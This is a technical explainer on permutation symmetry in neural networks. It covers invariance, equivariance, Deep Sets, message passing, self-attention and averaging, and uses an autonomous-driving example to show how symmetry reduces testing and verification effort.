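# Permutation symmetry in neural networks and what it means for testing and interpretability

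## What does it mean for a model to ignore the order of its inputs?

A neural network has permutation symmetry if reordering the items in its input either leaves the output unchanged or reorders the output in the same way. This matters wherever a model receives a collection whose order carries no information, such as the points of a laser scan, the atoms of a molecule or the tools available to a language model. A computer stores such a collection as a list, which puts the items in some order, and the model's output may depend on that order. Whether it does is a separate question from whether the output is good.

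Suppose a car is approaching a junction without traffic lights, and its sensors detect a bus, a van and a motorcycle. The car's software gives a model one row of numbers for each vehicle, containing its position, speed and heading. From these rows, the model computes a single probability of a collision in the next few seconds for the whole scene, and a predicted speed for each vehicle. The software could list the vehicles as bus, van, motorcycle or as motorcycle, bus, van. The collision probability should be the same for both orders. The three predicted speeds should also be the same, but listed in the new order, so that the bus's speed is still in the bus's row.

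Many driving models don't guarantee the same output when their inputs are reordered. *Fixed-Dimensional and Permutation Invariant State Representation of Autonomous Driving* (Duan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) describes the common design, which joins the numbers for each vehicle into one long vector. Listing the vehicles in a different order changes the vector, which can change the driving decision for the same scene. The order also changes on real roads. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Leng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) notes that irregular traffic changes which vehicles the car interacts with, and how they relate to one another, from one time step to the next.

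### Invariance and equivariance

An *entity* is one item in such a collection: here a vehicle, elsewhere a graph node, an agent, a tool or an answer option. A *permutation* is a reordering of a list. A list of n distinct entities has n! of them (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), so three vehicles have six. Write x for the list, P for a permutation and Px for the reordered list. A function f is *permutation invariant* if, for every x and every P,

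f(Px) = f(x)

and *permutation equivariant* if, for every x and every P,

f(Px) = P f(x).

The collision probability should be invariant, and the list of speeds should be equivariant. *Deep Sets* (Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues, 2017) defines both properties for networks that work on sets. Bloem-Reddy and Teh (2019) note in *Probabilistic Symmetries and Invariant Neural Networks* that invariance is the special case of equivariance in which permuting the inputs leaves the output unchanged.

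For example, suppose each vehicle has only a speed, in metres per second: 4 for the bus, 9 for the van and 2 for the motorcycle. Then x = (4, 9, 2). Let P move the last item to the front, so Px = (2, 4, 9). The speeds add up to 15 in either order, so the sum is invariant. Now subtract the average speed, 5, from each entry. The original list gives (−1, 4, −3) and the reordered list gives (−3, −1, 4), which is the same output with its last item moved to the front, so this function is equivariant. Each output depends on all three speeds, so an equivariant model doesn't have to process each entity separately, though applying one fixed function to each entity is the easiest way to get equivariance.

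Some functions have neither property. For example, a function might multiply the first number in a list by 0.5, the second by 0.3 and the third by 0.2, then add the results. It gives 5.1 for (4, 9, 2) but 4.0 for the same numbers in the order (2, 4, 9). An ordinary network layer also depends on order, because it learns a separate weight for each position in the list. *EquiFusion* (2026) reports that earlier models for predicting human movement from a list of body joints failed badly when the experimenters shuffled the joints at test time. Those models had seen only one joint order in training.

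A function can be invariant when the task requires it to be equivariant. Sorting the speeds from slowest to fastest returns (2, 4, 9) for every order of the input, so sorting is invariant. But it would be useless for predicting each vehicle's speed, since the bus's row would hold the motorcycle's speed.

A model that ignores the order of its input rows can still use each vehicle's place on the road, because that is one of the numbers inside the row. The permutations also cover only interchangeable entities. Duan and colleagues keep the car's own state and the road geometry outside the set, so the model can still tell its own car from other vehicles. For models that draw their outputs at random, Bloem-Reddy and Teh state the definitions in terms of probabilities, so that reordering the input must leave the distribution of outputs unchanged or reorder it to match. Two individual draws can still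 differ, which is why *EquiFusion*'s scores move very slightly under shuffling.

### The orbit of an input

*On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues, 2020) defines the *orbit* of an input as everything the permitted transformations can turn it into. For permutations, the orbit is every ordering of the same entities. Here is the whole orbit of (4, 9, 2), with the three functions from above applied to each member.

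| Listing | Sum | Difference from the average | Score with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 9, 2) | 15 | (−1, 4, −3) | 5.1 |
| (4, 2, 9) | 15 | (−1, −3, 4) | 4.4 |
| (9, 4, 2) | 15 | (4, −1, −3) | 6.1 |
| (9, 2, 4) | 15 | (4, −3, −1) | 5.9 |
| (2, 4, 9) | 15 | (−3, −1, 4) | 4.0 |
| (2, 9, 4) | 15 | (−3, 4, −1) | 4.5 |

An invariant function is constant on each orbit. An equivariant function can vary within an orbit, but its value on any one member determines its value on the rest. The slot-weighted score ranges from 4.0 to 6.1 across orderings of a single traffic scene.

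An orbit is smaller when some entities are identical. The orbit of (4, 4, 2) has only three members, because swapping the two fours changes nothing. When all the entities are distinct, the orbit grows very fast with the number of entities. Duan and colleagues observe that one scene with M vehicles corresponds to M! different inputs, and that a model without the symmetry has to learn the same correct answer for every one of them.

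### Built in, learned or averaged

A network can come to ignore the order of its inputs in more than one way, and these ways provide different guarantees. Bloem-Reddy and Teh treat an architecture as a class of functions, with each setting of the weights picking out one function. Symmetry is *built in* when every function in the class has it. It then holds before and after training, even if training goes wrong. This can be proved without inspecting the weights, because the proof is about how the layers fit together. Summing over the entities is one ingredient that makes it work.

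The guarantee is narrow, though. A network that returns zero for every scene is invariant but useless. The guarantee also covers only the part of the system that has the symmetric design. *Symmetries, neural nets and applications*, an introduction from early 2025, gives an example from image recognition. Convolutional layers slide one small filter across a picture, so shifting the picture shifts their output in the same way, but the dense layer that often follows them breaks this symmetry. In the car, an invariant network would not protect against upstream software that passes on only the first eight vehicles in its list.

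*Learned* symmetry comes from the training data. The usual method is data augmentation, which shows the network each training scene in many orders with the same correct answer. Lyle and colleagues stress that this doesn't in general produce an invariant function. Training reduces the average error over the orders, and that average can be small while the answers still differ from order to order. There are exceptions in simple settings. Duan and Montúfar (2025), in *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks*, prove that for networks without nonlinearities, under squared error, full augmentation has the same best solution as hard-wiring the invariance. However, practical networks have nonlinearities, and training may not reach the best solution.

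Papers disagree somewhat about how well learned symmetry holds up on unfamiliar data. *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (2023) shifted networks' inputs from transformed images of handwritten digits to transformed images of clothing, and found that the invariance learned from augmentation deteriorated quickly even under slight drift. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022) found that augmented networks kept much of their rotation invariance on new data, and were much closer in invariance to networks with built-in rotation symmetry than to untrained networks. It still recommended built-in symmetry as the safer choice where invariance is critical. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) reported a worse result for augmentation than either. On a task with three-dimensional rotations, it measured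 a departure from exact equivariance of about 11 with augmentation and about 4.4 without it, compared with roughly 0.000008 for the symmetric architecture.

These experiments all concern images or rotations, so they are only indirect evidence about reordered lists. For lists too, a measurement of learned symmetry applies to one set of weights on the data tested. The tiny residue in the last comparison can also appear with lists, because computers round their sums. Even a provably symmetric network's outputs can differ in the last few digits when the order of the additions changes.

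*Averaged* symmetry needs neither a special architecture nor special training. Run any model on every order of the input and average the answers:

f°(x) = (1/n!) × the sum of f(Px) over all permutations P.

The slot-weighted score averages 5.0 over the table's six rows, whichever row one starts from. If the output has one entry per entity, one puts each output back into the original order before averaging. Foit and Hogg (2025), in *Group Averaging for Physics Applications*, emphasise that this method makes any trained model exactly equivariant, and that the computation it requires is proportional to the number of transformations.

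Full averaging is also exact for every setting of the weights, so Lyle and colleagues class it with the architectural methods. The guarantee applies only to the averaged output, and the model inside remains as order-dependent as before. Averaging can be exact here because a finite list has finitely many orders. *Exact equivariance, kept through training* calls averaging "only ever approximate", but it is referring to rotations, of which there are infinitely many. Full averaging needs one run for each order, and the number of runs grows from six for three entities to 3,628,800 for ten.

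Averaging over only a few orders takes less computation than averaging over all of them, but the result can still depend on the input order. For example, averaging the slot-weighted score over the given order and its reverse gives 4.8 for (4, 9, 2) and 5.05 for (9, 4, 2). These are closer than the original scores of 5.1 and 6.1, but not equal. Close is good enough for many purposes. In *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry* (2025), a random sample of 32 transformations from a far larger set captured most of the improvement in test error. But sampling does not guarantee an identical answer under every order, even when it lowers the error.

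Sorting the input by a fixed rule turns every order into the same one, so the model needs to run only once. The output is then exactly invariant to order if the rule leaves no ties between different entities. Duan and colleagues illustrate a drawback with two vehicles described by two numbers each, (j, 2) and (1, 5), and sorted by the first number. When j is just below 1, the model receives approximately (1, 2, 1, 5). When j is just above 1, it receives approximately (1, 5, 1, 2). An imperceptible change on the road therefore swaps the two rows, and the output may jump. *Enforcing Symmetries on Pre-trained ML Models for Physics* (2026) warns of the same effect in a more general method, which averages over a handful of standard forms of the input. In Duan and colleagues' six benchmarks, a representation that summed over the vehicles had 62.2% lower error than the sorted one.

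### Relabelling neurons is a different matter

Neural networks have another permutation symmetry, which is easy to confuse with this one. The numbering of the hidden neurons, which sit between input and output, is arbitrary. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) explains that swapping two hidden neurons of the same kind, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the network's list of weights but not the function it computes.

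Consider a network with two hidden neurons, u = max(0, x₁) and v = max(0, x₂ + x₃), and output 3u + v. If we relabel v as the first neuron and u as the second, the output is written v + 3u, which has the same value for every input. But the order of the inputs still matters, because the network outputs 23 for (4, 9, 2) and 19 for (2, 4, 9).

A network with weights θ computes an output f(θ, x) from an input x. Relabelling symmetry means that permuting the neurons by Q leaves the output unchanged, so f(Qθ, x) = f(θ, x), while input invariance means that reordering the input by P leaves the output unchanged, so f(θ, Px) = f(θ, x). Ordinary networks have the relabelling symmetry automatically, but this doesn't determine whether their output changes when a list of vehicles is reordered.

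### Why arbitrary order is a nuisance

A model is harder to test, verify and interpret if its output depends on the order of its input list.

If order matters, a tester who gets a correct answer for bus, van, motorcycle still has five other orders of the same scene to check, any of which might produce a missed collision. The tester would look for something close to what Leng and colleagues define as *permutation sensitivity*, where the model makes different decisions for two orders of the same surrounding vehicles. Finding one such pair proves that the model is not invariant, but pairs that agree can't prove invariance unless they cover every possible case.

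Formal verification aims to prove mathematically that a property holds for every input in a stated set, for instance that the predicted risk exceeds some threshold whenever a vehicle within 50 metres is on a collision course. Without a known symmetry, that set has to include every ordering of every scene, and the proof has to cover them all.

An interpretability researcher wants to know which computations inside the network produce its output, such as those that raised the predicted risk when the motorcycle turned. If the network has separate weights for each input row, the weights that process a motorcycle in the first row may differ from those that process it in the third. An explanation that is correct for one ordering of the rows may then be wrong for another, even though the motorcycle's behavior is the same.

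## How is order-independence built into a neural network?

Building permutation symmetry into an ordinary network layer means forcing some of its weights to be equal, and for a single layer we can work out exactly which ones.

### A layer with two weights

Suppose a layer receives one number for each of three vehicles and returns one number for each. Write wᵢⱼ for the weight that connects vehicle j's input to vehicle i's output. Leaving aside the nonlinearity that usually follows, the layer computes

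y₁ = w₁₁x₁ + w₁₂x₂ + w₁₃x₃

y₂ = w₂₁x₁ + w₂₂x₂ + w₂₃x₃

y₃ = w₃₁x₁ + w₃₂x₂ + w₃₃x₃.

If the layer is equivariant, swapping the first two vehicles must swap y₁ and y₂ and leave y₃ unchanged. After the swap, the first output is w₁₁x₂ + w₁₂x₁ + w₁₃x₃, which must equal the original y₂ for all speeds. Matching the coefficients gives w₁₁ = w₂₂, w₁₂ = w₂₁ and w₁₃ = w₂₃. The third output stays the same only if w₃₁ = w₃₂. Likewise, swapping the second and third vehicles gives w₂₂ = w₃₃, w₂₁ = w₃₁, w₂₃ = w₃₂ and w₁₂ = w₁₃. The three diagonal weights are therefore equal, and so are the six off-diagonal weights. Combining these two swaps produces all six orders, so the remaining orders add no further conditions.

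Zaheer and colleagues prove the same for any number of entities. Equivariance requires the weight matrix W to satisfy WP = PW for every permutation P, and the only matrices that do so are

W = λI + γJ,

where I is the identity matrix, J is the matrix of ones, and λ and γ are two numbers for training to set. The n² weights have become two, and each output is

yᵢ = λxᵢ + γ(x₁ + … + xₙ).

Setting λ = 1 and γ = −1/3 in this layer gives the function from the previous section that subtracts the average speed from each speed.

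Applying the same nonlinearity to every entry preserves the equivariance. Zaheer and colleagues' proof that no other matrix works assumes an invertible nonlinearity, such as a sigmoid. The result also holds for max(0, z), a common choice that isn't invertible, because subtracting the layer's output at −x from its output at x recovers Wx.

In practice, each entity is described by several numbers, so λ and γ become small matrices. With four numbers per vehicle, an unrestricted layer for three vehicles has 12 inputs, 12 outputs and 144 weights, while the equivariant layer has two 4 × 4 matrices, or 32 weights. For fifty vehicles, the unrestricted layer has 40,000 weights and the equivariant layer still has 32. The same trained layer can therefore run on a scene with any number of vehicles, although it may be less accurate on vehicle counts not seen in training.

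The argument also works when a task permits only some reorderings. Two weights must be equal whenever a permitted reordering maps one weight's pair of positions onto the other's. For example, if the only permitted reorderings of three positions are cyclic shifts, the nine weights take three distinct values instead of two. Bloem-Reddy and Teh credit this rule to John Shawe-Taylor's 1989 work on "Symmetry Networks", and trace interest in such networks back at least to Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book on perceptrons.

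A deep network stacks many layers, and the stack is equivariant if every layer is. For two equivariant layers g and h, h(g(Px)) = h(Pg(x)) = Ph(g(x)). To produce a single answer for the whole scene, the network ends with *pooling*, which combines the entities' representations with an operation that doesn't depend on their order, such as a sum, mean or maximum.

### Deep Sets

The best-known invariant design is Deep Sets, from the paper of the same name by Zaheer and colleagues. It computes

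f(X) = ρ(Σ φ(x)),

where the sum runs over all the entities x in the collection X. Here φ is a network that encodes one entity at a time, with the same weights for each, and ρ is another network that turns the sum into the output. No restriction on ρ is necessary, because the sum has already discarded the order.

Predicting collisions requires information about pairs of vehicles, which ρ can recover from the sum even though φ receives only one vehicle at a time. For example, let φ(x) = (x, x²). For speeds of 4, 9 and 2, the two sums are u = 15 and v = 101. From these, ρ can compute (u² − v)/2 = 62, which is 4×9 + 4×2 + 9×2, the sum of the products of all pairs.

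Zaheer and colleagues prove that this works in general, under conditions that differ between two cases. In the countable case, all the possible entities can be numbered 1, 2, 3, …. If φ(x) = 4⁻ᶜ, where c is the number assigned to entity x, then the sum written in base 4 has a 1 in the c-th place after the point exactly when that entity is present. The sum therefore identifies the whole set, and ρ can map it to the value of f for that set. Every function of such a set therefore has the Deep Sets form, as long as no entity appears twice.

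In the continuous case, each entity is a real number between 0 and 1, the number of entities n is fixed, and f is continuous. Here φ(x) = (x, x², …, xⁿ) is enough, because the sums of the powers determine a polynomial whose roots are the original numbers. For the three speeds above, the sums are 15, 101 and 801, which give the polynomial t³ − 15t² + 62t − 72, with roots 2, 4 and 9. (The speeds lie outside the range 0 to 1, but the algebra is the same.) The roots come in no particular order, so ρ can recover the numbers but not their order in the list. The roots vary continuously with the sums, so ρ is also continuous.

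When each entity is described by several numbers, Zaheer and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result, that the Deep Sets form can approximate any continuous invariant function as closely as desired, again for a fixed number of entities. The 2025 survey *Advances in Set Function Learning* still gives the theorem this way.

### How wide the sum has to be

In the countable case, the sum is a single number, but computers can't use this construction in practice. *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets* (Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues, 2021) illustrates why with collections of 256-by-256-pixel greyscale images. There are so many possible images that some meaningful ones must be assigned enormous numbers, and adding one of these images to a collection changes the sum by far less than any computer can detect.

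Neural networks with the usual nonlinearities compute continuous functions, but the base-4 code is highly discontinuous, since two nearly identical entities can have completely different codes. In *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets*, Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2019) prove that no other code avoids this problem. They also prove that if φ and ρ have to be continuous, representing every continuous invariant function of n numbers requires φ to output at least n numbers. This *width* of n is also enough, even for collections that vary in size up to n.

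The proof uses the maximum. Suppose some φ and ρ compute the largest speed for lists of any length up to n. For speeds 4, 9 and 2, the sum is φ(4) + φ(9) + φ(2), and applying ρ to it gives 9. Subtracting φ(9) leaves φ(4) + φ(2), and applying ρ to that gives 4. Subtracting φ(4) leaves φ(2), and ρ gives 2. The sum therefore determines all three speeds. In the same way, two different collections of n speeds can't have the same sum. But a continuous function can't map an n-dimensional region into a space with fewer dimensions without sending two different points to the same place, so the sum must have at least n entries.

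One might object that nobody needs the exact maximum. Approximating it takes a width of only one, because

(1/a) log(Σ eᵃˣ)

exceeds the largest x by at most (log n)/a. With a = 1, it gives about 9.008 for the three speeds, and increasing a makes the error as small as one likes. However, Wagstaff and colleagues showed in 2021 that other functions don't allow this shortcut. Their example sorts the numbers from largest to smallest and alternately adds and subtracts them, which gives 9 − 4 + 2 = 7 for the speeds. If the width is even one less than n, the worst-case error over inputs between −1 and 1 is no better than that of a model that outputs a constant. A network that sorts its inputs first can compute the same function trivially.

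The bound applies to the hardest functions, and many useful ones need much less width. A sum needs a width of one, and an average needs two at most. Wagstaff and colleagues (2019) trained networks to predict the median of a set. The error fell as the width increased, then levelled off at a width smaller than the set. That width grew roughly in proportion to the set's size. The researchers suggest that the networks were estimating the median from the kind of data they had been trained on, rather than computing it exactly. The theorem also doesn't show that training will find a good φ and ρ, so a practical model may need a width greater than n.

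Adding layers can also make up for how little each layer can do under the symmetry constraint. The width bound applies to networks that encode each entity separately before summing, but many practical models first apply several equivariant layers, so each entity's representation already contains information about the others. Li, Lin and Shen (2022), in *Deep Neural Network Approximation of Invariant Functions through Dynamical Systems*, give conditions under which a deep stack of simple equivariant layers, followed by a simple invariant layer, can approximate any invariant function.

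### Sum, mean or maximum

All pooling operations ignore order, but they differ in what else they discard. Suppose a second scene contains two copies of each vehicle in the first, with speeds 4, 4, 9, 9, 2 and 2. The sum doubles, but the mean and the maximum stay the same, so a model that pools φ(x) by either of them cannot count the vehicles here. The maximum also discards all but the largest value in each entry of φ(x), so a few entities may determine the whole output.

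In *Permutation-equivariant neural networks applied to dynamics prediction*, Guttenberg, Virgo and colleagues (2016) trained networks to predict the motion of colliding discs, then tested those trained on 12 discs on scenes with only two. The mean squared error was 0.370 with mean pooling and 0.012 with max pooling. They explain that a disc's motion depends mostly on its nearest neighbor, whose effect max pooling can pick out but mean pooling averages with the rest. These are old results on a small task, but the right pooling operation depends on how the entities affect one another in other tasks too.

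### Pairs, graphs and message passing

In Deep Sets, ρ has to reconstruct any interaction between entities from the sum, which may be hard to learn. Guttenberg and colleagues instead gave the network pairs of entities directly. In their layer, the output for entity i is

yᵢ = (1/n) Σⱼ f(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where f is a small network of its own. The layer is equivariant because the same f handles every pair and the sum over j ignores order. On scenes with eight discs, an ordinary network had an error of 0.095. Stacking three pairwise layers with a very simple f reduced this to 0.062, and a four-layer f reduced it to 0.028. So about half of the improvement came with the simple symmetric layers, and the other half came from a better model of what happens between two discs.

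The same method extends to triples and larger groups. There are n!/(n − k)! ordered groups of k entities, which for ten vehicles is 10 when k = 1, 90 when k = 2 and 720 when k = 3. When k = 10, each group is a complete ordering of the scene, so the method becomes full averaging. Wagstaff and colleagues describe Deep Sets as the member of this family that needs the least computation, and note that many current networks for sets and graphs resemble the version with k = 2.

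*Message passing* restricts the pairs to those that a graph connects. A graph consists of nodes and of edges that join some pairs of nodes. Here the nodes could be vehicles, with an edge between any two that are within 30 metres of each other. Each node v has a representation hᵥ, and in each round the network replaces it with

U(hᵥ, Σ M(hᵥ, hᵤ)),

where the sum runs over the neighbors u of v, and M and U are networks shared by all the nodes. Renumbering the nodes, together with their edges, only reorders the results. After several rounds, a node's representation can contain information about nodes several edges away.

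But message passing cannot distinguish some graphs that have different structures. Suppose six vehicles have identical input rows. In one scene they are connected in two separate triangles, and in another they are connected in a single hexagon. In both scenes, every node has exactly two neighbors and starts with the same representation. In each round, every node combines its representation with two identical ones, so all the nodes in both scenes end the round with the same representation. Pooling then combines six identical representations in each scene, so the network returns the same output for both, whatever its weights and however many rounds it runs.

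The scenes are quite different, though. A radio warning passed between neighbors would reach all six vehicles in the hexagon but only three in the triangles. The network can't distinguish the scenes because it bases each update only on a node's immediate neighbors. Permutation invariance doesn't prevent it from doing so, since no renumbering turns two triangles into a hexagon and an invariant function may give them different outputs. The network can usually tell them apart if the rows contain something distinctive, such as each vehicle's position. A network that processes triples of nodes can also detect the triangles directly, but the computation grows with n³.

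### Self-attention

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, combine entities by *self-attention*. Put the entities in the rows of a matrix X. Three learned matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, turn each row into a query, a key and a value. The layer scores each pair of entities by multiplying the query of one with the key of the other:

S = (XW_Q)(XW_K)ᵀ / √d,

where d is the length of a query. The softmax function then turns each row of S into positive weights that add up to one. Calling the resulting matrix A, the output is

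Y = AXW_V,

so each entity's output is a weighted average of all the values.

Showing that this is equivariant takes only a few steps. Replace X by PX, the same entities in another order. The scores become (PXW_Q)(PXW_K)ᵀ/√d = PSPᵀ, which is the old table of scores with its rows and columns reordered in the same way. Softmax works on each row separately and doesn't depend on the order of the entries within it, so it gives PAPᵀ. The output is then

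(PAPᵀ)(PXW_V) = PA(PᵀP)XW_V = PAXW_V = PY,

because PᵀP is the identity matrix. The other parts of a standard transformer layer process each row separately with shared weights, so they preserve the equivariance. Pooling at the end makes the whole network invariant.

The proof assumes that the layer has no information about positions. A position encoding adds a different vector to each place in the list, and these vectors stay in place when the entities move. A causal mask, which lets each token use only itself and the tokens before it, also depends on positions. Language models normally have a causal mask and usually a position encoding too, so they aren't equivariant even though attention itself is.

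Self-attention is closely related to the two-weight layer. If all the scores are equal, every entity receives the average of the values. Transformers then add back the entity's own representation, which gives a multiple of the entity plus a multiple of the sum. Self-attention also shares a weakness with mean pooling. Duplicating every entity in the list leaves each entity's output unchanged, because softmax divides the same total weight among twice as many rows.

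### Averaging and sorting

The methods so far constrain the network's layers. The alternative from the previous section is to leave the layers unconstrained and either average the network's output over all n! orders of the entities or sort the entities into a standard order before the network receives them.

*Frame averaging* lies between the two. For each scene, a rule selects a small set of standard listings, which must be the same whatever order the scene arrives in. The network runs on each selected listing and averages the outputs. The average is exactly invariant because every order of the scene leads to the same runs. If the rule sorts vehicles by distance from the junction and the bus and van are equally far away, it selects two listings instead of all six. If there are no ties, it selects one listing, and the method reduces to sorting. If all the entities tie, it selects every order,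 and the method saves no computation.

Frame averaging doesn't remove the jumps that sorting can cause. When the bus and van tie, the output is the average of two runs, but when the bus moves a millimetre closer, the output comes from only one. Sorting a graph into a standard form is also much harder than sorting a list. Comparing the standard forms of two graphs would show whether they are the same apart from the numbering of their nodes, and no known algorithm can check this quickly for all graphs.

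| Method | Work for n entities | For n = 10 | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sets | one encoding per entity | 10 encodings | may need a wide sum; interactions are hard to learn |
| Pairwise layer or self-attention | one calculation per pair | 100 pairs per layer | cost grows with n² |
| Message passing | two messages per edge | up to 90 messages per round | gives some different graphs the same output |
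| Sorting | one run of the network | 1 run | output can jump when two entities change places |
| Frame averaging | one run per selected listing | 1 to 3,628,800 runs | jumps, and many runs if there are ties |
| Full averaging | n! runs | 3,628,800 runs | cost |

Averaging is more practical when few reorderings are permitted. Kicki, Skrzypczyński and Ozay (2020), in *A New Neural Network Architecture Invariant to the Action of Symmetry Subgroups*, trained networks to estimate the area of a four-sided figure from the coordinates of its corners. Starting the list from a different corner or reversing its direction doesn't change the area, but swapping two neighboring corners produces a different figure. Eight of the 24 orders therefore give the same area. They built in only the four that vary the starting corner and keep the direction.

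Kicki and colleagues compared five networks of about the same size. Two averaged over the four orders, and three had the invariance built into their layers. All five were invariant to the choice of starting corner, but their average test errors ranged from 7.5 to 23.4 thousandths of a square unit. The most and least accurate networks both had the invariance built into their layers. The scores are from 2020, but they show that networks with the same invariance can differ widely in accuracy.

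### What the constraint removes and what it leaves

The constraint only prevents a model from using an entity's place in the list. According to Bloem-Reddy and Teh, an equivariant model's output for an entity can be any function of that entity's own row and the unordered collection of all the rows, as long as the function is the same for every entity. Their version also allows random noise and assumes that the outputs are independent of one another given the inputs. Any other limitation comes from the particular design. For example, taking the mean of the rows discards how many there are.

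Sometimes an entity's position in the list carries information. If the upstream software lists the most dangerous vehicle first, an invariant model can't use this ranking unless each vehicle's rank is included in its row. Guttenberg and colleagues did something similar for discs of two different sizes. The network's inputs didn't include the sizes, and its predictions were clearly worse than for identical discs, so the researchers gave each disc an arbitrary label from which the network could learn how that disc behaved. The network remains exactly equivariant because each label stays with its disc. Without such a label, two entities with identical rows always receive identical outputs.

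### Does built-in symmetry still pay at large scale?

A large enough model might learn the symmetry from enough data, in which case building it in would only limit the designer's choices. Most of the recent debate about this concerns rotational symmetry, especially in models of molecules.

*Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) reports experiments on networks that predict the forces between atoms, and concludes that built-in rotation symmetry matters even more as models grow. It acknowledges that the case for dropping the symmetry has been growing. The operations that guarantee it are complex and slow, and networks without it have performed well at protein folding and at predicting the shapes of molecules. Some work found that, with data augmentation and enough computation, such networks matched symmetric ones.

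The tutorial *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (August 2026) gives more weight to the practical objections. It reports that researchers are again relaxing or dropping built-in symmetry, particularly in molecular work, and cites results suggesting that exact symmetry may hinder scaling as more data becomes available. It adds that the main bottleneck in industry is often the time people spend developing and debugging a model, rather than computation. The tutorial argues against blanket rules for or against built-in symmetry and recommends more systematic comparisons with augmentation.

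The tutorial also warns that a steeper scaling curve, meaning an error that falls faster as data increases, doesn't necessarily mean better accuracy on small datasets. In an invented example, a symmetric model's error is 10/D^0.5 after D training examples and an ordinary model's is 3/D^0.3. The ordinary model has the lower error with 100 examples (0.75 against 1.0) and the symmetric model has the lower error with a million (0.01 against 0.048), so a comparison at a single dataset size can favor either one.

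These results carry over to permutations only in part. The complaint about slow, complicated operations applies much less, because the symmetric layer for lists has fewer weights than the ordinary one, and self-attention is equivariant unless the designer adds positions. The success of large language models, which the tutorial mentions, isn't evidence against permutation symmetry, because the general-purpose self-attention they rely on already has it. Augmentation also looks less promising for long lists, because ten entities have millions of orders and training can show the model only a tiny fraction of them for each scene. An exact constraint could still make training harder for lists, and experiments on rotations can't settle whether it does.

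## How many fewer cases must a tester cover?

Built-in symmetry lets a tester skip cases. If a model is exactly permutation invariant, one test of a scene gives the output for every order of the same vehicles, so the tester can check one list from each orbit instead of every list. This works only if the correct answer doesn't depend on the order either, and if the whole system under test is invariant, not just one component.

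### Counting orbits

Suppose each of three vehicles can have a speed of 2, 4 or 9. There are 3³ = 27 possible lists of speeds but only ten orbits. One orbit contains the six orders of three different speeds. Six orbits have exactly two equal speeds and contain three lists each, and three orbits have all speeds equal and contain one list each. The total is 6 + 18 + 3 = 27 lists.

In general, let each of n entities be one of k kinds, where a kind is a complete row of numbers. There are kⁿ ordered lists. The number of entities of each kind determines the orbit, so we can draw an orbit as n dots separated by k − 1 bars. The dots before the first bar are the entities of the first kind, the dots between the first and second bars are those of the second kind, and so on. The drawing has n + k − 1 places, and choosing which of them hold bars gives

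C(n + k − 1, k − 1) = (n + k − 1)! / (n! (k − 1)!)

orbits. For ten vehicles of four kinds, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 lists and C(13, 3) = 286 orbits.

In *Permutation Invariant Policy Optimization for Mean-Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2021) count the configurations of a team of identical agents by grouping them according to how many different states appear. For ten agents and four states, the groups contain 4, 54, 144 and 84 configurations, which again total 286. They use this count to measure how many cases a learning algorithm has to consider, and note that it grows polynomially with the number of agents, while the number of ordered lists grows exponentially.

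In an equivariant model, a vehicle's output can depend only on its own kind and on the unordered collection of the other nine. The vehicle can be any of four kinds and the others can form C(12, 3) = 220 collections, so the tester has 4 × 220 = 880 different outputs to check. Each run returns an output for every vehicle in the scene, so the same 286 runs produce all 880. Without the symmetry, the tester would have to check ten outputs for each of the 1,048,576 lists.

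### Why the saving can't exceed n!

A list of n entities has at most n! different orders, so an orbit has at most n! members. The kⁿ lists therefore form at least kⁿ/n! orbits, so the number of cases can fall by a factor of at most n!.

The saving is smaller when scenes contain identical entities. If a scene has c₁ entities of the first kind, c₂ of the second and so on, its orbit has n!/(c₁! c₂! … cₖ!) members. Ten vehicles of four kinds must include some identical ones, so even the largest orbits have only 25,200 members. If all ten vehicles are identical buses, the orbit has one member.

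| Entities | Kinds | Ordered lists | Orbits | Saving | Ceiling (n!) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 27 | 10 | 2.7 times | 6 |
| 10 | 4 | 1,048,576 | 286 | 3,666 times | 3,628,800 |
| 20 | 4 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 1,771 | 6.2 × 10⁸ times | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| 10 | 100 | 10²⁰ | 4.3 × 10¹³ | 2.3 million times | 3,628,800 |

With 100 kinds, about 63% of the lists contain ten different vehicles, so the reduction is close to its maximum. But testing 4.3 × 10¹³ orbits at a thousand tests per second would still take about 1,350 years. And 100 kinds is a very coarse description of a vehicle, since two numbers, each rounded to one of ten levels, already give that many.

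Fewer tests also don't always mean less computation. Suppose a model is invariant because it averages an ordinary network's outputs over every order of the input. Each test then runs the network on every member of the orbit, so testing all 286 orbits takes 1,048,576 runs, as many as testing every list without the symmetry. *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry* proves that making a model exactly symmetric by averaging can require a number of queries proportional to the number of transformations, while approximate symmetry needs only a number proportional to its logarithm. But if the symmetry is only approximate, a tester can't skip the other orders. Deep Sets and sorting give exact symmetry with only one run per test.

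### Continuous inputs

Real speeds vary continuously, so there are infinitely many lists and orbits, but the symmetry still shrinks the region a tester has to cover. Sorting a list is one of the permitted reorderings, so an invariant function satisfies f(x) = f(sort(x)). If the model gives acceptable outputs for all sorted lists, it does so for all lists. When each of n speeds can be anything from 0 to 1, the sorted lists fill 1/n! of the input space.

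A tester can try only finitely many points in this region, so it matters how far an untested scene can be from the nearest tested one. The largest such distance is the *fill distance*. Chaimanowong and Zhu (2024), in *Approximating invariant functions with the sorting trick is theoretically justified*, analyse it for learning an invariant function from sample points, but the geometry is the same for test points. They prove that sorting two lists never moves them further apart. For example, (4, 9, 2) and (8, 3, 2) are 7.2 apart, but sorting gives (9, 4, 2) and (8, 3, 2), which are 1.4 apart.

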